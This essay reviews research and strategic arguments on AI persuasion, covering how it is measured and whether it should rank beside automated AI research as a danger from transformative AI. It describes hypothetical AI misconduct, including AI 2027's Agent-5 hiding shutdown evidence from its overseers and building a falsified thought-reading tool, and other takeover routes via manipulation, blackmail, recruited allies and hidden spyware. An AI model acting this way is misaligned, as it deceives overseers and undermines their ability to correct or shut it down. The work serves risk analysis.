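# AI Persuasion in Strategy for Transformative AI

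## What AI persuasion means and how it is measured

AI persuasion is the influence that AI systems have on what people believe, want, pay attention to or do. Most of the work on it concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Hundreds of millions of people talk to these chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and political campaigns have reportedly begun using them to exchange messages with voters. Persuasion is also part of a wider debate about how to prepare for AI far more powerful than today's, though it has received less attention there than AI's ability to write software and do research.

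### What counts as persuasion

*Artificial Influence* (2023) defines AI persuasion as any process in which an AI system changes its users' beliefs. Burtell and Woodside, who wrote the paper, deliberately don't require intent. For example, Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, although nobody at Google intended this.

Persuasion can change more than beliefs. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) also counts changes in people's preferences, emotions, attention, sense of who they are and expectations of one another. For example, a general who comes to think that all the other generals support a coup may join it, and the expectation then comes true. Linch excludes plain force, such as a robot pointing a gun, and simple payment. Persuasion in this broad sense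 is any other directed influence, fair or unfair, on what people believe, want, attend to or do.

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can intend anything, so the word "directed" is hard to apply to one. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) describe a way to avoid this problem by looking at what produced the behaviour: examples in the training text, a reward during training, or an instruction. By this standard, a chatbot that flatters because its training rewarded flattery is persuading, even if no developer asked for flattery, while Lemoine's case is borderline.

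Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" more narrowly, to mean giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as something else. Jones and Bergen prefer the wide sense for practical reasons, because a system instructed to change somebody's mind will probably mix fair and unfair methods. In experiments, "persuaded" usually means that people's answers changed, regardless of the method the AI used.

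### An adviser and a flood barrier

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives the most useful classification of the methods. It divides influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Persuasion is the kind that a person can, at least in theory, resist. It includes both rational persuasion and manipulation, and deception is a special case of manipulation. Suppose a mayor has to decide whether to spend the city's money on a flood barrier, and an AI adviser recommends building it.

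In rational persuasion, the adviser gives the mayor a century of flood records, the engineers' cost estimate and the sea-level assumption that the recommendation depends on. The mayor can have someone else check all of this, and can reject the recommendation. El-Sayed and colleagues define rational persuasion as output that supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Such output can also stir emotion. A photograph of the last flood, for example, can be good evidence of what floods do. But they class a sound argument in jargon that the mayor cannot follow as disguised manipulation rather than rational persuasion.

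Manipulation can also win the mayor's approval with figures that are all true. The adviser might first show the mayor a tunnel scheme at ten times the price, which nobody would build, so that the barrier looks cheap by comparison. People judge a price against numbers they saw earlier, and this trick bypasses reason, so it works best on a mayor who does not notice it. Manipulation can also work against reason. A daily stream of messages about drowned children may sway a mayor who knows what the messages are meant to do and still thinks the barrier is a poor buy.

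Deception leaves the mayor with a false belief, as when the adviser cites a survey of the river bank that does not exist. Language models also invent sources by accident, so Jones and Bergen keep the term "strategic deception" for a system that can give the true answer and gives the false one only where a reward or an instruction favours it. A single invented survey looks the same in both cases, so a tester has to change the reward or instruction and see whether the falsehoods change with it.

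El-Sayed and colleagues admit that these categories are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence on exercise and shame a client's body in the same session. The distinction still matters because the harms differ. Manipulation causes what they call a process harm, because it damages the mayor's ability to decide even if the barrier turns out well. Rational persuasion doesn't cause this harm, but it can still lead to a bad outcome. For example, the barrier might push the water into the next town, which neither the mayor nor the adviser had the information to foresee.

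Now suppose the mayor reads none of the material and signs because the adviser has been right about thirty decisions in a row. This is deference, which means accepting a conclusion because of the adviser's record, without checking the reasons. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes it as relying on another entity because one perceives it as more capable than oneself. Deference is something the listener does, so it can occur whether the adviser is honest or uses any of the tricks above.

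Deferring to an AI can also be sensible. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the "track-record" argument that if an adviser is reliably more accurate than you, you will be right most often by replacing your own judgement with its verdict, because mixing in your own reasons lowers your accuracy. For example, if an adviser is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and the mayor it advises is right on 70%, with independent errors, they will disagree on 32% of questions, and the adviser will be right in about 89% of those disagreements.

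Lange still rejects full replacement and thinks the mayor should treat the advice as one weighty reason among others. The mayor should be wary of deferring when the question lies outside the adviser's proven field, when there are signs of bias, when a comparable authority disagrees, or when the mayor knows something the adviser probably did not consider. The arithmetic also has a weakness, because it assumes errors are random. If an adviser gives honest advice thirty times and false advice on the one decision that matters, its excellent record is worthless for that decision.

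### Four tiers, and why the top one is not hypnosis

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch sorts persuasive ability into four tiers, and admits that they are crude:

- the median human
- the median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making a sale or a diplomat in a negotiation
- the peak human, such as Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai in diplomacy, or Bill Clinton in face-to-face politics
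- superhuman, which means meaningfully better than the peak on several important dimensions

Linch imagines the last tier as something like a politician substantially better than Clinton, who would still fail to win over plenty of people. This picture does not require "cognitive exploits", inputs that would hijack human thinking the way a hacker's code hijacks a program. The LessWrong post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* describes a similar limit. It expects powerful AI to be able to get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as turning on a trusted human adviser, but not to convince them that 1 + 1 = 3.

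A system might reach the top tier without using unfair means. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, points out that the easiest way to get someone to do something is to find something that really is in their interest and show them the evidence. For example, an AI adviser might notice that a barrier along the old railway line would also carry the road that the mayor's opponents have wanted for years, and so win over a hostile council using only true statements. Binder treats this as a lower bound on what AI could do, and thinks that for sufficiently intelligent models even this bound is well above human level. The argument seems sound, but it covers only cases where a shared benefit exists, and someone who wants the mayor to act against the city's interest would need other methods.

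The tiers also help clarify a disagreement that is partly about wording. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the best current models superhuman "on paper" because they have beaten champion debaters in text conversations. Linch, using the same study, places them between the professional and peak tiers in the laboratory, and between the median human and the professional outside it. Persuasion has several dimensions, including chatting briefly by text with a stranger about policy, keeping up a relationship for years, and building a movement.

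### What an effect of eight points means

Most numbers in the field come from one basic design. Researchers ask people how far they agree with a statement, such as "the city should build the flood barrier", on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign some people to talk with an AI instructed to argue for the statement and the rest to a control group. Afterwards everybody rates the statement again. If the treated group averages 58 and the control group 50, the persuasive effect is 8 points. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) defines its effect as this difference in average opinion between the groups after treatment.

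The control group matters because someone who has just rated a statement may keep thinking about it and change their rating by a few points without anyone trying to persuade them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group also chatted with an AI, but on a neutral topic, so the comparison separates the effect of arguing from the effect of chatting. The study also averaged three questions for each attitude and adjusted for where each person started, to reduce noise.

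An effect of 8 points does not mean that 8% of people changed sides. Take 100 people in each group, count everyone above 50 as a supporter, and assume that without the conversation the treated group would have looked exactly like the control group. All three of these results give the same effect:

| Control group | Treated group | Effect | Treated people who changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people at 30, 50 at 70 | 50 people at 38, 50 at 78 | 8 points | 0 |
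| 50 people at 30, 50 at 70 | 30 people at 30, 70 at 70 | 8 points | 20 |
| 50 people at 46, 50 at 54 | 50 people at 54, 50 at 62 | 8 points | 50 |

A small shift in everyone's opinion can convert no opponents if they are strongly opposed, or all of them if they start close to the midpoint. In the 2026 experiments, the AI systems moved opinion by about 14 points on average, and 48% of initial opponents finished as supporters. Neither figure can be calculated from the other, and the 48% is a raw share with no control group rate subtracted. Simon compares a 10-point shift to entering a bar mildly against beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

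A percentage increase in persuasiveness can also be mistaken for points of opinion change. If one way of prompting a model shifts opinion by 8 points and another shifts it by 10, the second is 25% more persuasive, a difference of 2 points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report that post-training, the further training that shapes how a finished model behaves, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. That figure is a relative increase in the size of the effect, not a 51-point change in opinion.

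Participants give up nothing by moving a slider, so some researchers also measure behaviour. In one of the 2026 experiments, participants received a £1 bonus and chose how much of it to give to the charity Save the Children; an effect of 8 points would mean eight pence more per person on average. Burtell and Woodside, drawing on the psychologist Carl Hovland, warn that people can seem persuaded and then carry on as before. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues went back to their participants months later, most of the effect on opinion had gone.

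Even a lasting effect on behaviour can't be applied directly to strategic questions. It is measured only among people who had the conversation, so if one citizen in twenty has it, an effect of 8 points shrinks to 0.4 points across the city. It is also an average over strangers, while the concern may be whether a particular mayor signs a particular order. A model could also be more persuasive than an experiment shows, because a better prompt, extra tools or more training may draw out more of its ability. Evaluators call this elicitation, and Linch suspects that experiments so far have done too little of it.

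### Transformative AI and the research loop

The strategic debate concerns transformative AI, which Karnofsky's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* defines roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. Many people who plan for it watch especially for automated AI research, in which AI does the research and engineering that produces better AI. They do so because this could create a feedback loop. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how better AI would supply more research labour, which would find better algorithms and training methods, which would in turn produce better AI.

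The loop could run without new computer chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Forethought models it with computing power held constant, so all the progress comes from software. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find. If one doubling of software quality doubles the research labour, the next doubling will arrive sooner than the last if it takes less than twice as much work, and later if it takes more.

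Some of this may already be under way. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the findings of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

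Against that background, persuasion can look like a side issue. Researchers have often measured it in experiments, but few people have worked out what it would mean for the arrival of transformative AI. The strategic questions are whether treating it as a side issue is a mistake, and what developers and governments would do differently if they made it central.

People who put research and engineering first argue that automating them would soon bring every other ability, including persuasion. Linch thinks superhuman persuasion is among the most important dangers and likely to play a part in the earliest routes to AI takeover, in which AI systems gain irreversible control over the future. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* emphasizes trust and dependence, because officials will come to follow systems that are nearly always right, however well those systems argue. Simon doubts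 that skill at persuading people in chats will lead to much influence on a society where attention is scarce and settled views are hard to change. Tadepalli sees no evidence that it has done so yet.

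## Why research and engineering capabilities have come first

In a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) on how an AI system could come to power, Bostrom gave an early version of the argument for putting research and engineering first.

### Six superpowers

Bostrom, a philosopher, lists six tasks that would matter to such a system. A system that excels at one of them has what he calls a "superpower".

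| Task | What it would allow an AI to do |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Recruit human supporters, talk its way out of confinement, sway states and organisations |
| Hacking | Steal computing power and money, escape confinement, take over infrastructure or military robots |
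| Technology research | Create weapons, surveillance systems and the means to settle space |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy influence, services and hardware |

He defines these superpowers relative to everyone else, so only one system at a time can hold each one. This is a stricter standard than superhuman persuasion, which several competing AI models could reach in the same year.

Intelligence amplification differs from the other skills on the list because a system that is good enough at improving AI can give itself the skills it lacks. Bostrom says these could include empathy and political acumen, and he warns against picturing advanced AI as a clever nerd with no feeling for people. An early system might well be like that, since improving AI resembles mathematics and programming, but it would not have to stay that way. If he is right, progress in AI research gives early warning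 of every other ability, unlike progress in persuasion, which mainly indicates persuasive ability.

Bostrom thinks that strategizing and social manipulation could also lead to the full set of superpowers, for instance if a system got human programmers to focus on improving it. That route looks slower, because humans would still be doing the research. He also suspects that any one superpower would require general intelligence, with possible exceptions such as a specialised engineering AI. If he is right, an AI that is superhuman only at manipulation is unlikely to appear, and a separate plan for one would be of little use.

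A system that can build things may also have little need to convince people. In the takeover that Bostrom describes, researchers build a system that learns to improve itself, prepares in secret and then acts openly. During the secret preparation, the AI might use social manipulation to get its guards to connect it to the internet or to recruit people for physical work. But it could instead hack its way out, take control of robots and automated laboratories, or earn money and pay for help. Bostrom mentions hijacking politics as another route to power, but thinks it may be needlessly slow compared with machines that build their own infrastructure.

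One scenario in the book, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, shows how little persuasion this might take. An AI works out how to design proteins that assemble themselves into tiny machines. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, then finds one person it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the vials that arrive. The AI needs superhuman research ability to design the proteins, but only the skill of an ordinary human swindler to fool one gullible person.

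The strongest argument for putting research and engineering first is that, although an AI would need human help, ordinary persuasive skill would be enough to get it, so better persuasion would hardly change the outcome. But this conclusion depends heavily on the technology. If self-assembling machines are impossible or take decades to develop, an AI will need chips, power stations and factories that thousands of people run, and will have to keep those people cooperative for years.

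The link between intelligence and power is also questionable. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects that Bostrom credits human dominance to a fairly small increase in brain size, when the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect. Davis suggests that a supercomputer might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse. A commenter in the same discussion asks why general intelligence should get the credit, when the ability to pass on culture seems to be what made humans powerful. This weakens the assumption that problem-solving is the ability that matters most, though it doesn't favor persuasion in particular, because culture includes storing and finding knowledge as well as convincing people of it.

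### One tool among several

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, turned the research-first view into a month-by-month story. A fictional company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, because it wants to beat its Chinese and American competitors. Four milestones mark its progress in the ending where the race continues:

- March 2027: AI does the work of the best human coder in AI research, faster and cheaply
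- August 2027: AI does the same for all the thinking involved in AI research
- November 2027: AI is vastly better at AI research than the best human researcher
- December 2027: AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task

In the forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues, persuasion has no milestone of its own and arrives with the remaining capabilities in December, a month after AI research becomes vastly superhuman. A gap that short would leave little reason to plan for persuasion separately. But they say progress over the year could plausibly be about five times slower or faster, and at a fifth of the speed the gap would be five months.

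The gap is short because AI speeds up research. By September 2027, OpenBrain's algorithms improve as much in a week as they would in a year without AI. At that pace, an ability that human researchers would need ten years to develop would take about ten weeks, if it depended only on better algorithms.

An AI could learn a great deal about persuasion from books, recordings and transcripts, and *AI 2027* assumes that its most advanced system, Agent-5, quickly surpasses human experts in new fields using material that is easy to get. But to find out whether a conversation changed how someone votes next year, an AI has to wait a year or simulate people very accurately. Lasting persuasion might therefore lag behind skills that an AI can practise without people. This would support putting research first, but automating research might then not deliver every other ability as quickly as the argument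 assumes.

Agent-5 uses persuasion alongside its other abilities throughout the last part of the story. In the chapter "Superhuman Politicking", it reads the company's messages and emails and becomes better at office politics than any group of humans. It keeps the committee overseeing it from seeing evidence that would lead to a shutdown. It also builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. Here it persuades mostly through engineering. Later, Agent-5 advises most senior officials, trades favours among politicians and convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while also designing products, factories and weapons of its own.

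Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately avoid claiming that a superintelligence could convince anybody of anything, and say their story would still make sense if Agent-5 had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist. This is close to Bostrom's view of the person with the vials, in which persuasion is necessary but requires only ordinary skill.

Even so, the plot depends on human decisions. The oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-5's predecessor despite signs that it is working against the company, and the story's more hopeful ending branches off from this vote. Two members voting the other way would have reversed the result. As late as December 2027, Agent-5 holds back from a coup because humans could probably still shut it down. If lobbyist-level skill is enough to sway decisions like these, the date on which AI becomes a superhuman persuader would matter less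 than how committees come to trust an AI and what independent information they have.

### A problem perhaps ten times smaller

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, judged AI persuasion's threat to humanity's long-term future to be "maybe 10x smaller" than that of standard alignment failures. In those failures, powerful AI systems pursue goals that their developers did not intend. Her number was not based on a calculation, and it predates ChatGPT.

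The comparison covers only what she calls the persuasion problem "as distinct from the alignment problem". For example, governments and ideological groups might use persuasive AI to keep their followers and convert others. Today an ideology loses strength as it spreads, because children drift from their parents' beliefs and converts misunderstand what they have joined. Highly persuasive AI could prevent much of this loss, which would benefit the ideologies that spread most aggressively. In the worst case, this could lead to permanent authoritarian rule, or to groups so isolated from one another that they can no longer cooperate. An AI that deceives people to seize power for itself falls mostly under the alignment problem.

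Barnes adds that the two problems overlap. She writes that it might be equally reasonable to say that a quarter of scenarios resembling alignment failure would involve significant persuasion across society, and that almost all would involve some deception. If alignment failures carry 10 units of risk and the separate persuasion problem carries 1, persuasion would play a significant part in 3.5 of the 11 units (a quarter of the 10, plus the 1), or about a third. Anyone who quotes the tenfold figure alone will therefore underestimate how often persuasion appears. Preventing persuasion wouldn't necessarily remove a third of the risk, though, since an AI might succeed by other means.

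Her reasons for ranking persuasion lower are similar to Bostrom's. Once AI can plan strategically at a superhuman level, manipulation is just one way it might gain power, and the power-seeking itself deserves more attention. She also expects most measures against either problem to help with the other, and thinks protection from manipulative systems very probably requires progress in alignment. Still, she thinks work on persuasion could be well worthwhile if good measures were available, since a problem a tenth the size may be easier to reduce.

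At the top of the essay, Barnes says that she dwells too much on whether dangerous persuasion would arrive before misaligned AI capable of strategy. The bigger risk may come after developers have solved alignment in a narrow sense, when AI systems do as their users ask but still distort how people think about what they value. The research-first argument does little to address this risk, because an obedient AI with excellent research skills would persuade on behalf of whoever was using it, and better alignment in the narrow sense would only make it do so more reliably.

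### Justifications and explanations

Some reasons for studying persuasion less, such as the arguments from Bostrom and Barnes, would justify doing so if true. Others only make persuasion harder or less attractive to study, and would apply just as much if persuasion were the greater danger.

Past false alarms justify being slow to believe alarming claims about AI persuasion, but they do little to justify not investigating them. Barnes thinks that people who worried about a decline in society's ability to reason have mostly been wrong. She doubts that social media increased polarisation, and the measurable effects found in studies of propaganda and misinformation were small, such as one or two percentage points of vote share. She therefore asks for stronger evidence than usual before accepting that AI persuasion is a serious problem.

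Measurement is a more practical obstacle to AI persuasion. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests or whether each step of a formal proof follows, thousands of times overnight. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Slightly super persuasion will do* guesses, though with doubts, that AI will become superhuman in such "verifiable domains" long before it becomes superhuman at persuasion.

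Measuring persuasion over a few minutes is not hard. Barnes calculates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute conversations with an AI, each followed by a question about their opinions. But the answers might not reflect what people believe, and any change of opinion might not last. Finding out whether a conversation changed how someone acts requires following them for longer, and by then many other things will have influenced them too.

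This difficulty explains why researchers can measure coding better than lasting influence. It doesn't justify caring less about influence, and may be a reason to worry. In *AI 2027*, an earlier system passes honesty tests on machine learning tasks, where researchers can easily separate honest from dishonest answers and train it accordingly, but on philosophical questions it keeps telling users what they want to hear. Barnes similarly argues that training on customer feedback rewards a system for confirming what people already believe. So where researchers can't check the answers, training may teach persuasion without anyone intending it.

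Experiments on persuasion also need many participants. Clark (2026) reports in the newsletter *Import AI 462* that the June 2026 comparison of AI with expert humans took 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. Anyone can rerun a coding test on a new model within hours of its release, but a study like this needs thousands of new conversations. Linch notes that academic studies lag well behind the newest systems, and judges that AI's persuasive abilities are much less well understood than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics.

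Ethics limits these experiments further. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posed as various people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and the researchers dropped the study after a public backlash. Linch calls the study unethical but thinks it was more realistic than laboratory work, because people who use AI to cause harm won't follow ethics rules either. The experiments that most closely resemble harmful use are therefore often unethical to run. Testing whether an AI can write a faster sorting algorithm doesn't raise this problem.

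Persuasion is also tied to partisan disputes. Barnes expected worries about it to be overblown partly because the influence of social media had become a culture-war topic. As an example, she says platforms wrongly took down posts suggesting that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, treating them as conspiracy theories. Anyone who proposes to limit manipulative AI can expect an argument about who decides what is manipulative. It seems likely that this has put some strategists off, but this is an inference that Barnes does not make.

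AI safety researchers may also study research automation partly because they know it best, though this is an inference. Many of them write code and see AI getting better at it every day, while few have run a political campaign or negotiated a treaty. This explanation fits Linch's observation that software engineers have adopted AI very widely, while industries that depend on persuasion have adopted it at about the normal rate for office work. But adoption would look the same if AI were less useful for persuasion, in which case the researchers' priorities would be partly right.

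### What strategists have left undone

Many people study AI persuasion, so it is not neglected in that sense. By 2024, there was enough work on persuasion and deception by language models for Jones and Bergen to review it. Linch describes a growing number of experiments and a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies, which found no significant difference in persuasiveness between humans and language models. Anthropic compared Claude 3 with human persuaders, and OpenAI tested its models on arguments like those in the Reddit forum. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied political persuasion. Research on elections is older and covers canvassing, propaganda and foreign interference. Barnes drew on it when she judged how much influence AI might have.

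There is also strategic writing on the subject. Besides its tenfold comparison, *Risks from AI persuasion* contains scenarios for five and ten years ahead, in which governments, companies and the public respond to persuasive AI in better and worse ways. Burtell and Woodside discussed AI persuasion as a danger to human control in 2023. According to Linch, though, many people in AI safety still treat persuasion as "one thing among many to track". This is one informed person's impression, not based on a count of papers or funding.

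The contrast with automated AI research gives firmer evidence. METR tracks how long a task AI models can complete, and has assessed how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. In July 2026 it discussed a new paper that models whether AI could speed up AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found it inadequate to support its conclusion. Among other faults, METR criticised the sample size and coarse questions of a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. The section was still specific enough for an outside reviewer to identify these faults.

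Researchers have measured AI persuasion many times but have modelled and reviewed it much less. The supplements to *AI 2027*, for example, include detailed forecasts of when AI will match the best coders and how quickly it will improve after that, and others cover AI goals and security. None is devoted to persuasion, although the story relies on it at several turning points.

Threat models are the first thing missing. These are step-by-step accounts of who would persuade whom to do what, and with what access. Experiments measure how far a short chat moves the average stranger on a 100-point scale. A threat model for the 6–4 vote in *AI 2027* would instead describe how two particular committee members might come to vote differently, how long they had worked with the AI, and whether they had any source of information it did not control. Researchers could then use it to decide which experiments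 were worth running. For this vote, they might test whether people who have relied on an AI adviser for months will overrule it when their own engineers object.

Forecasts are scarce as well, partly because they need a clear target. Barnes proposed one, based on a test in which people are told that an AI may lie to them and can fabricate images and video, and then talk to it for as long as they like. The AI counts as highly competent at persuasion if about half of them come away trusting it more than their other sources, and still do over the next few days. She gave a rough probability that this level of persuasion would become possible well before AI could plan over long periods, and called her numbers "very made-up". *AI 2027* estimates how long each step in research ability would take human researchers, then adjusts for the help they would get from AI. A forecast of persuasion could use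 a similar method, allowing for the slow feedback from real people.

Strategists also lack plans tied to levels of persuasive ability. A capability threshold is useful only if somebody has decided what happens when a model reaches it, and developers disagree about whether to track persuasion at all. Barnes recommends training models to be truthful and well calibrated, avoiding naive customer feedback as a training signal, and prohibiting manipulative uses. These rules are sensible, but they would apply equally to a mediocre persuader and a superhuman one. A plan would have to specify, for instance, how persuasive a model must be before its developer stops letting it advise the committee that decides whether to shut it down.

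## The case for treating persuasion as a central danger

In December 2026, Linch set out a case for ranking persuasion among the most important dangers from AI. It has five premises:

1. AI systems already persuade about as well as humans do.
2. They can become much better than the best humans, and are reasonably likely to do so soon.
3. Superhuman persuasion is a key ability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to AI takeover.
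4. Persuasion at or above the level of the best humans could be catastrophic even without a takeover.
5. People should do much more to reduce and counteract its effects.

### From today's chatbots to superhuman persuaders

Premise 1 has the most evidence. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than both champion debaters and professional fundraisers in text conversations. Linch calls the "human range" rating fairly conservative and expects most researchers who run such experiments to rate AI higher.

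Tests may also understate how persuasive the models are. Linch compares two results for GPT-4o. OpenAI paid contractors to rate arguments the model had written in the style of a Reddit debating forum, and they placed it at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When the Zurich researchers secretly ran the model on the forum itself, it reached about the 98th percentile at changing users' minds. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's test measured opinions of the writing, while the Zurich experiment measured changed minds. The secret accounts also lied about who they were, which probably helped.

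None of this shows that AI will go far beyond the best humans, and the arguments for premise 2 are more theoretical. One is that different people respond to different persuaders. A preacher may move someone who ignores salespeople, and a patient friend may succeed where both fail. A system that could imitate all three, and choose the right one for each listener, would persuade more people than any one of them, even without inventing a new technique.

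Binder supports premise 2 with an analogy from finance. A market maker buys shares from people who want to sell now and sells them later to people who want to buy. It keeps a small margin, and everyone gains from the trade. A persuader can profit in the same way by finding deals that benefit both sides. An AI that understood the interests of thousands of people could find far more of these deals than a human negotiator.

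Humans may be much closer to the limit in persuasion than in mathematics, which is some reason to doubt that AI could far surpass them at persuasion. Persuading other people has probably affected who had children for as long as humans have lived in groups, while skill at algebra has not. But evolution prepared people to win over a few dozen others whom they knew personally, so this objection is weaker against a system that learns from millions of conversations.

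Some people who build AI have expected premise 2 to come true. Tadepalli quotes a 2023 post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that superhuman persuasion would come "well before" superhuman general intelligence. Linch has become somewhat less confident that superhuman persuasion will come before fully automated AI research.

Much of the case would hold even if AI only matched the best human persuaders. The takeover premise would lose support, but Linch says that peak human ability could be enough for the other catastrophes. The reason is probably scale, since Bill Clinton could talk to only one room at a time, but a company could run a million copies of a model with his skill.

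Premise 5 needs a reason to think that countermeasures would work, which the other four premises don't provide. Working on even an enormous danger is a poor use of effort if nobody can reduce it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had this doubt in 2020, when he made an earlier argument for taking persuasion seriously.

### Why small gains could matter

Kokotajlo was writing when GPT-3 was new, and his argument doesn't depend on superhuman persuasion. He expected persuasion tools to improve slowly and defences to improve too. He did not think AI propaganda would drive the world insane, but he thought the balance might shift towards the persuaders before AI could do everything humans can.

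He used "persuasion tools" to mean several kinds of software. Some analyse an audience to help a campaign design its messages, some choose what people read, and some talk to people directly. Others coach a human persuader using everything known about the target, which a chatbot might do well even if it is too clumsy to hold anyone's attention itself.

Kokotajlo thought AI persuasion tools could improve early because they need only language skills and data, not general intelligence. Software was becoming able to cheaply measure subtle traits such as a person's ideology, so a developer could train a system to change those traits. The tools would also learn faster than earlier propagandists, who had to wait for slow, noisy signs of whether a campaign was working.

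He also thought persuasion could become much more effective. Some strategies work only when a persuader has refined every step for a particular kind of person, and no human has enough conversations to do this. In his invented example, a persuader learns from a tool that a certain series of questions flusters most people in one demographic group. If the persuader then sympathises and changes the subject, half of them will go along with a related argument the next week, compared with a normal rate of 10%.

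Even modest improvements can have large effects because they compound. One of Kokotajlo's examples is a tool that makes messages spread 10% better. If each person who receives a message passes it to 1.1 times as many people as they otherwise would, the twentieth round of sharing reaches about 6.7 times as many people. He also gives the example of a coach that makes requests 30% more likely to succeed. If a campaigner needs three officials to agree, and each independently has a 50% chance of agreeing, the chance that all three agree is 12.5%. With the coach, each official's chance rises to 65%, and the chance that all three agree rises to about 27%.

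Kokotajlo held that the date that matters is the last day on which people can still reduce the risk from AI, which may come well before an AI takes over. Worse collective judgment brings that day closer, even if AI develops no faster. Suppose AI will escape human control in five years, and governments need four years to agree on a safeguard and build it. They can wait up to a year before starting. If propaganda and mutual distrust stretch the four years to six, the safeguard will come a year too late even if they start now.

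Kokotajlo gave 5% credence to persuasion tools mattering even more than AI alignment, and wanted someone to investigate more thoroughly than he had. He doubted that anyone could do much to stop the tools from improving, but thought forecasting them would still help people plan, because the best AI policy depends on how well society will be reasoning when the policy is needed.

He estimated a 5% chance that persuasion is at least as big a problem as alignment. This is compatible with Barnes's guess, a year later, that the problem is about ten times smaller than alignment. A 5% chance makes persuasion's expected size at least 5% of alignment's, and the less extreme possibilities add to that. Both numbers are rough personal judgments, but neither would justify ignoring the subject.

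The weakest part of Kokotajlo's argument is his evidence that technology had already made collective judgment worse. He relied on an impression that this judgment had declined over the previous decade, despite search engines and Wikipedia. He also mentioned suggestions that the printing press helped cause Europe's religious wars and that radio helped totalitarian movements. But printing also spread science, and both the wars and the movements had many other causes.

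### An AI with human allies

In Yudkowsky's protein scenario, the AI needed only one gullible person because it could design machines that assembled themselves. Without such machines, an AI would need the help of many people. The LessWrong post *Slightly super persuasion will do* argues that an AI only a little more persuasive than the best humans could get this help.

The argument starts with the dictators of the twentieth century, who had only human abilities yet could order whole populations to build factories and weapons, including Stalin's atomic bomb. An AI that helped a human ally gain this kind of power could have the ally order people to build the infrastructure it needed. It could support many ambitious people and concentrate on those who made progress, so it would not have to pick the right ally in advance. It could also wait for a crisis, as Lenin did for years before war gave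 him an opportunity. Unemployment caused by AI might create such a crisis.

A quicker route would be to persuade the head of an AI company. According to the post, such people would probably be easier to persuade than most, because they tend to believe that AI will turn out well and are attached to what they have built. An AI that succeeded could hide spyware in the code that programmers around the world write with the company's models. It might also reach nearly a billion people through the company's chat service.

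A sceptical commenter asked what an AI would do with political power if it still needed humans to run the economy. Another replied that it would convince everyone that the alignment problem was solved, speed up the construction of robots that could replace human workers, and take over once it had them. This seems the most plausible version of the story, because the AI would be telling people something they badly wanted to hear and asking them to build machines they already had commercial reasons to build. *AI 2027* describes similar steps. People would have even more reason to believe the AI if trusting AI usually turned out well, as *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* predicts.

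Another version of this danger requires less ability from the AI. A likeable AI might attract a few engineers, security experts and political organisers who would never have met otherwise. It could act as a go-between they all trusted and help them work together to win over a politician, improve the AI or discredit its critics.

The main reply is that societies notice and push back. The post reports a friend's view that there is something like an efficient market for power. In an efficient financial market, easy profits are rare because other traders have already taken them. Political rivals are likewise already looking for easy ways to gain power, and they react when someone else finds one. People who narrowly avoid a swindle can also warn everyone else, whereas a computer program stays vulnerable to the same attack until somebody fixes it.

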